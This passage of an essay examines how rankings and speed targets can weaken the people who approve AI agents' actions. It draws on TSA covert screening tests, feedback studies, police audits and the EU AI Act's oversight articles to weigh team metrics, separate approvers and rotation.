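Even a well-designed test fails if the people running it want good results or can't keep it secret. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its screeners at American airports by sending people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), local TSA staff normally ran these tests, but in 2015 headquarters also hired a contractor to run them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the earlier local ones. Officials suspected screeners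 had recognised the local testers, since some airports struggled to find volunteers their staff did not know. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent TSA headquarters no results from the planted X-ray images, partly because of incompatible software. The agency later concluded that the images were good for keeping screeners alert but not for deciding what to teach them.

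### Private feedback, team figures and separate approvers

An organisation can keep its measurements but stop publishing individual ranks. The doctors in the trial by Meeker and colleagues received their comparisons by email, which suggests that feedback can work without a public leaderboard. A pharmacist quoted by CIDRAP, however, credits competitiveness and says that "public shaming works". The trial did not compare private emails with a public list, so it cannot show which works better. In Barankay's study, furniture salespeople sold more when they no longer knew their rank, so even private rankings can discourage people.

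Conaway argues that company-wide token totals are meaningless and individual scores harmful, and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case instead. Conaway grants that individual counts can help find skilled users who could teach others, but has heard of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to beat them. Conaway also warns that rewarding output could make developers more willing to accept poor AI-written code without rigorous review, but presents this as a likely consequence, not a finding.

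The approval model gives some support to using team figures. If a finished task raises a supervisor's standing only an eighth as much in a team of eight, the value of rank falls from 20 to 2.5 and the approval threshold falls from 3% to 1.25%, so the supervisor again refuses the 2% requests. But a team average also weakens the penalties for carelessness, by the same factor, and it can hide a dangerous reviewer. If seven supervisors approve 5% of bad requests and one approves 40%, the average is about 9%. One solution is to publish speed only for teams and give each supervisor their own seeded-audit results in private.

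A more thorough change is to separate the person who approves an agent's actions from the person who gets credit for its output, so that the approver can't gain rank by approving. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this separation. So does evidence from New York, where central police auditors found far more unlawful stops than the officers' own sergeants did. The TSA's covert tests also support it, although they concern who tests the screeners, not who gets credit for a short queue.

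Assigning approvals to a separate checker does not guarantee strictness. When the TSA stopped using an outside contractor to run its annual certification tests, pass rates dipped, and officials told GAO that the agency's own staff had been less flexible than the contractor. Strictness probably depends on whether the checker has a reason to want a particular result. A separate approver may also know less about the work, and may refuse too much if only harmful approvals count against them.

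Checking all day can be dull. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. Rotating people between running agents and approving the actions of agents they do not run might keep approvers interested and familiar with the work, provided that colleagues do not start approving each other's agents' actions as favours.

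### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring and credit scoring. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

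Neither duty applies yet. An amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law will now apply from 2 August 2028.

Neither article covers pay, targets or rankings, so a company could follow their wording and still rank its overseers by speed. A regulator might argue that an overseer who loses a bonus with every refusal lacks the authority or support that Article 26 requires, but this would be an interpretation of the law. California's warehouse quota law is more direct because it bans quotas that workers cannot meet safely.

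Many AI agents will also fall outside these rules. The refund agents and most coding agents probably would not count as high-risk. But the dashboard might, because Annex III covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A simple count of closed tickets is unlikely to qualify as AI, but software that uses a model to score supervisors could itself need human oversight.
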